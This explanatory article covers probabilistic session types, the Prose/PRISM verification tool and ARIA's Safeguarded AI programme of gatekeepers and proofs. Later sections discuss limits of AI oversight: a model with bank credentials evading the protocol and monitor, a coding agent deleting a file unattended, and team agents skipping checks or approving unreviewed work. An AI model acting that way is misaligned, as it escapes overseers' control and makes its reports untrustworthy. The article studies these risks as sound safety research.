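The variable `c` holds the calculator's position in its type. After receiving a number, the calculator moves to position 1, where the scheduler picks either a certain answer or the flip. Position 6 marks the end of the protocol, which this calculator never reaches. When two modules contain the same action name, such as `c_u_answer`, PRISM makes them take that step together, which represents a message. If only one module contained the name, PRISM would let it take the step alone, which would represent a message with no receiver, so the translation adds a module that blocks such steps. Junge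 and colleagues prove that each step of the types corresponds to one step of the PRISM model, and vice versa.

Fairness is difficult to handle because PRISM can only impose it on all choices alike, including the tests on data. Allowing unfair schedulers does not change the highest probability of deadlock, because a run that ends in deadlock is finite and counts as fair. For liveness, the tool first finds every state from which some fair scheduler could keep a participant waiting forever. PRISM then calculates the highest probability of reaching one of those states, and subtracting it from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability of liveness.

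### The Prose tool and its measurements

The tool, Prose, is about 2,800 lines of OCaml, and a separate prototype infers types from programs in the paper's small language. The team used GPT-6 Astra to help implement the prototype and Claude Fable to help with Prose. They tested twelve protocols on an Apple M4 laptop with 16GB of memory. The times below include type inference, translation and all three checks.

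| Protocol | States | Time (seconds) | Safe | Deadlock-free, at least | Live, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth login | 19 | 0.61 | yes | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Knuth–Yao dice | 74 | 0.68 | yes | 0.17 | 0 |
| Dining philosophers | 19,579 | 1.26 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Leader election | 14 | 0.62 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Monty Hall, switching doors | 20 | 0.62 | no | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Monty Hall, staying | 20 | 0.63 | no | 0.34 | 0.34 |
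| Multiparty workers | 1,222 | 0.64 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Less reliable calculator | 43 | 0.63 | yes | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The other four protocols have between 15 and 68 states, take about 0.6 seconds each, and are safe, with both bounds equal to 1.

The login protocol shows how the two bounds can differ. A connection succeeds with probability 0.6; otherwise, two participants exchange `retry` messages forever while the others wait. After connecting, the service cancels with probability 0.4 and then deadlocks by trying to message a participant that does not exist. Deadlock therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the protocol avoids it with probability 0.76. A run is live only if a login follows the connection, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

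A protocol can have a low figure without being badly designed. The dice protocol simulates a six-sided die with coin flips, and the benchmark's programs keep running only if the result is a one. Its deadlock-freedom of 0.17 is therefore the probability of rolling a one. Similarly, the Monty Hall figures give the player's chance of winning the car. But both protocols fail the safety check, and the theorems apply only to systems that pass it, so the figures describe the types and guarantee nothing about programs.

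The running times are encouraging but come from small models, and PRISM spends most of each run building the model. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of participants, though it can be far less when participants mostly wait for one another. In the workers example, the ten participants have more than a million combinations of positions, but the protocol can reach only 1,222 of them.

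Junge and colleagues also compared types with programs on a chain of workers that calculates factorials, in which each worker may fail. When PRISM checked the programs directly, it had to track the value of every variable, and with 14 or more workers it ran out of its default 1GB of memory. The types leave out these values, but they give a weaker lower bound on the probability of success. Each worker after the first fails with probability 0.3 if it receives a number below 100 and 0.5 otherwise. Because the types don't include the number, the worst scheduler can always pick 0.5. For 5!, the programs succeed with probability 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, while the bound from the types is only about 0.02.

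### Limits of the bounds

The bound can be loose even for a very small program. In one example, a program tests whether "true" is true. If so, it sends a message that its partner is waiting for. Otherwise, it flips a fair coin that may leave the partner stuck. The program always succeeds, but the types do not record the test's result, so the bound for liveness is 0.5. A low bound may therefore reflect a lack of detail in the types, and an engineer would have to look at the program to find out.

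The system also covers only synchronous communication, in which the sender and receiver act at the same moment, but messages on a real network usually wait in queues. Junge and colleagues leave queues to future work, along with delegation and participants that join during a run. They also plan to add real-time requirements, which PRISM can already analyse in some probabilistic models.

The user writes the probabilities into each flip as fixed numbers. Prose does not estimate them or check them against a running system, and it does not accept ranges like those of Aman and Ciobanu. The bounds can be sensitive to these numbers. If switching the counter down failed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, its guaranteed probability of deadlock-freedom would fall from 0.64 to 0.44.

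## The ARIA projects and what a verified protocol can guarantee about AI agents

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to obtain probability bounds for AI systems that act in the physical world. Its first programme director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, objected that existing safety methods only take samples. Evaluations put a finite list of questions to a model, and red-teaming relies on skilled users to think of ways to provoke unsafe answers, so neither method supports claims about untested inputs.

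The design in ARIA's original programme thesis had three main parts. A *world model* is a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system acts. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are harmful and limits how probable they may be. A *proof certificate* is machine-checkable evidence that the AI system meets the specification in that world model. A "gatekeeper" would then keep the system within those limits.

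For an AI system that balances a power grid, the world model might describe how demand varies and how lines fail, and harm might mean a blackout. The requirement, as ARIA put it to applicants, amounts to:

```
For every model m in M:   Pr_m(harm caused by deployment)  ≤  ε
```

`M` is a set of world models, because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. `ε` is the level of risk that society accepts. Frontier AI models would help to write the world models and search for proofs. Nobody would have to trust their proofs, since a separate, formally verified checker would reject faulty ones.

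### The £85,000 protocol project

Technical Area 1.1 was meant to supply the theory, in the form of languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and hoped the projects would lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages.

Several things ARIA wanted were close to Yoshida's field. It wanted languages that could combine probability with choices that have no probability attached, as Markov decision processes do, and that could describe systems that run side by side and must agree at their shared interfaces. Session types are a theory of such interfaces for systems that interact by exchanging messages.

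In her project, "Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes", Yoshida planned to develop a theory called ProST, for probabilistic session types. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives the award as £85,000 and names no other team member. Her Oxford colleagues Sam Staton and Alessandro Abate received £682,000 and £234,000 for their projects in the same area.

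ARIA planned to fund the first phase until September 2025. By November, it had marked the project and six of the other 21 in the area as closed. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists the project as closed.

The November 2026 paper on probabilistic multiparty session types may not be the project's result. In it, Junge and colleagues credit two ARIA grants by number but don't name the projects, and Yoshida has worked on two other ARIA projects that could also account for the funding.

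### Business processes and medicine supply chains

One of the ARIA projects is "Towards Large-Scale Validation of Business Process Artificial Intelligence", which Yoshida leads with Parker. It was one of nine projects in Technical Area 3, the applications part of the programme. The team also includes Adrián Puerto Aubel and Joseph Paulus, a co-author of the November 2026 paper, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

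The project concerns AI that analyses or automates a company's routine procedures, such as approving an invoice. The team planned to describe these procedures as probabilistic models, analyse them with PRISM and compare the AI systems against safety benchmarks. Industrial partners would try the method. PRISM could calculate, for example, the highest probability that an invoice is paid without approval. The project does not appear to have published results under its own name.

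The other project, SAILS, concerns supply chains for chemicals and medicines. The software company HASH leads it, with Yoshida, Parker and Puerto Aubel as its Oxford partners. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), Yoshida was to develop probabilistic session types for this project too. The partners' work covers questions such as how much safety stock to hold and what to do when a shipment gets too warm. ARIA reports that the HASH team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

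Puerto Aubel works with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as a process advances. He points out that software can derive such models from data, a technique called process mining. This would help users of Prose, who have to supply every probability themselves. However, records of how clerks handled invoices may be a poor guide to how an AI system will handle them.

Yoshida's public statements about this work are short. In a joint statement in 2025, she and Parker said they aimed to provide "quantitative guarantees that support the safe deployment of these systems". They also credited ARIA with making room for rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety. In HASH's announcement, she welcomed the chance to combine the company's experience of safety-critical industries with her group's research. She takes no position on the wider risks of AI in either statement.

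### The programme changes course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled Technical Area 2, which would have developed specialised AI for writing world models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

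The £18 million set aside for that work went to the mathematical tools in Technical Area 1. ARIA then focused its applications on cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. First-round projects in Technical Area 3 could run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

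The change also had a political reason. The original plan was to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. It has also dropped the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models from open release. A gatekeeper can't protect against a model that someone runs without one, so ARIA now focuses more on making society's software and infrastructure harder to attack.

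The new plan is in some ways closer to Yoshida's subject than the old one. Dalrymple listed "auditable multi-agent systems" among the toolkit's new uses, and the revised thesis names concurrent software and the correctness of distributed protocols as possible applications. ARIA warns that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a complex concurrent system behaves correctly in every possible order of events. Session types can avoid the need for such a direct proof, but only if someone can write the protocol and the programs pass the check.

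### Putting a language model inside a protocol

A language model is a network of numerical weights, which a session type checker cannot examine. The model outputs text that may not be what the other programs require. Any guarantee made in advance must therefore come from ordinary code placed between the model and those programs.

Suppose a company uses a language model to approve purchases. A buyer program (`b`) sends a request to an approver (`a`), which approves or refuses it, and the buyer then tells the bank (`k`) what to do:

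```
b → a : request(int) ;
a → b : { approve :  b → k : pay(int) ; end
          refuse  :  b → k : cancel ;   end }
```

The approver is a short program that consults the model:

```
b?request(x) ;
reply = ask_model(x), waiting at most 30 seconds ;
if reply is exactly "approve"  then  b!approve  else  b!refuse
```

The buyer receives `refuse` if the model writes a poem or doesn't answer before the time limit expires. A type checker can approve this program without any information about the model, because both branches send a message that the protocol allows. If the other two programs also pass, the system is communication-safe and live as long as the programs and the network keep running.

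The guarantee does not depend on the model's error rate either, because the approver's type allows any result of the test on `reply` without assigning probabilities. An engineer could replace the model with a better or worse one and keep the same proof.

But the guarantee holds only if the model has no other way to act. If it also has the password to the company's bank account, it can make a payment without sending any message in the protocol. A runtime monitor can't detect such a payment either. It can block a `pay` message that arrives too early, but not a payment made through a web browser.

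The computer scientist Erik Meijer has proposed a stricter arrangement for agents that can use software tools. His talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026) begins with a coding agent deleting a file while he wasn't paying attention. He wants an agent to write a program with a checkable proof before it acts, and he uses types to separate the actions it proposes from their effects in the world. His approach limits what one agent may do, whereas session types control how several participants communicate, so a system could use both.

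### Well-ordered messages, bad decisions

The approver can follow the protocol and still approve a fraudulent invoice. The type `request(int)` requires the amount to be a whole number, but places no limit on it and doesn't require the goods to exist. Researchers have extended session types with logical conditions on the data, and Yoshida's Turtles project has produced software for one such system. A condition could stop the approver from accepting anything above £1,000, but it couldn't establish that an invoice for £900 is genuine, because that depends on facts outside the messages.

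In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) studied a different kind of failure that arises when agents work together. They gave software and consulting tasks to teams and to single agents, and traced why the teams could behave less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. These failures can occur even when every message arrives in the right order and no agent is left waiting.

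The remedies they tested suggest a more limited use for protocols. Group chats and mutual critique, which add conversation, did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. A global type can include a safety lead as a participant and forbid any release until that participant sends `cleared`. Type checking would then ensure that no other program skipped this step, but not that the safety lead had looked at the work before sending the message, which is the behaviour that went wrong in the teams.

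### Where the probabilities come from

To calculate how often the purchasing system pays a fraudulent invoice, an engineer has to replace the choice in the approver's type with a probability. Somebody must estimate that probability for the model.

Testing can only support a modest claim about the model's error rate. If the model approves none of 1,000 fraudulent test invoices, the engineer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all the tests about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a mistake. Even then, the figure applies only to invoices like those in the tests. The rate may change when the developer updates the model, or when fraudsters learn which wording the model accepts.

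Combining agents introduces another assumption, about whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose two agents check each invoice and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fraud only 0.25% of the time. If they run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same invoices, in which case the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate is still 5%. A probabilistic model that treats their mistakes as independent would give 0.25% in both cases, and PRISM would not detect the error because its calculation would be correct for the model it was given.

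The engineer could avoid estimating anything by leaving the choice open, but the worst scheduler would then approve every fraudulent invoice. The guaranteed probability of catching one would be zero, which is a valid but useless bound. Under ARIA's requirement that a guarantee hold for a whole set of models, the engineer could instead specify a range, such as an error rate between 1% and 10%, but Prose accepts only fixed numbers.

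Another difference is that ARIA wanted a bound on the probability of harm, while the main theorems of Junge and colleagues concern deadlock and liveness. Under their theory, a run that promptly pays a criminal is live and one that gets stuck before the payment is a failure, though the company would prefer the stuck run.

### Commitments instead of message order

Turtles, a project on Yoshida's own grant record, ran from 2016 to 2023 and concerned systems in which software agents act for people and organisations. The project summary that UKRI published makes a similar criticism. It argues that protocols about the order of messages help to coordinate such agents but are "too low-level" to serve as contracts between autonomous parties, because they leave out what the parties owe each other.

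The project proposed to add *commitments*. In research on multi-agent systems, a commitment usually has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result:

```
C( supplier, buyer,  buyer pays £500,  supplier delivers by Friday )
```

Once the buyer pays, the supplier is committed to delivering the goods by Friday. It discharges the commitment if they arrive by then and violates it otherwise. The supplier may still deliver before payment, send progress reports or hire a courier. A session type that puts payment before delivery would forbid the early delivery, although nobody would object to it. But it would allow the supplier to take the money and send a `delivered` message without sending any goods.

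This answers part of the objection that correct messages are not the same as good conduct. Commitments give autonomous agents more freedom while making clear who has failed whom. For AI agents, that could help reduce the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues observed, since each unresolved problem would have a named debtor. But someone still has to find out whether the goods arrived, and recording a violation does not prevent it or undo the damage. An AI agent also cannot pay compensation, so in practice the debtor would have to be the person or organisation it represents.

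The Turtles project set out to develop the theory and software for this. The four papers on its Oxford record all appear from their titles to be about session types and related protocols, and the summary of its findings also describes session types. This record is stronger evidence that Yoshida's group saw the gap than that the group closed it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

There is a wider debate about whether such guarantees are possible for AI in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues made the general case for them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes combining a world model and a safety specification with a verifier that shows whether the AI system meets the specification. Their main reason, which also motivates the ARIA programme, is that tests cannot cover every situation in which a powerful system might act.

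Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols with fully specified rules. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules for situations of practical interest, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to derive strong guarantees about those situations.

ARIA anticipated this criticism. In its original thesis, it set out to disprove the claims that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that verifiable AI would be too expensive to compete, and that nobody would use it. It answers the first by arguing that a world model can be inexact. The model can deliberately allow more behaviour than the real system has, so that a guarantee for the model also covers the system. Session types also allow extra behaviour when they leave out the values in messages.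 This extra behaviour weakens the bound, and for something as complex as a human body, the model might have to allow so much that no useful guarantee remains.

The best evidence for ARIA's position comes from software. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Such proofs have always taken a great deal of work, and ARIA is betting that AI will make them much easier to produce. Dickson's objection has less force for software, because programmers write the rules that software follows, and for protocols, because designers choose the possible messages and their order.

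In its revised thesis, ARIA expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans would have to audit carefully. It adds that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use. For the purchasing system, an auditor would have to find out whether the approver is the program that passed the check, whether the model has any other route to the bank, and whether the protocol requires approval before payment. ARIA leaves open how much AI can help with this work, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.
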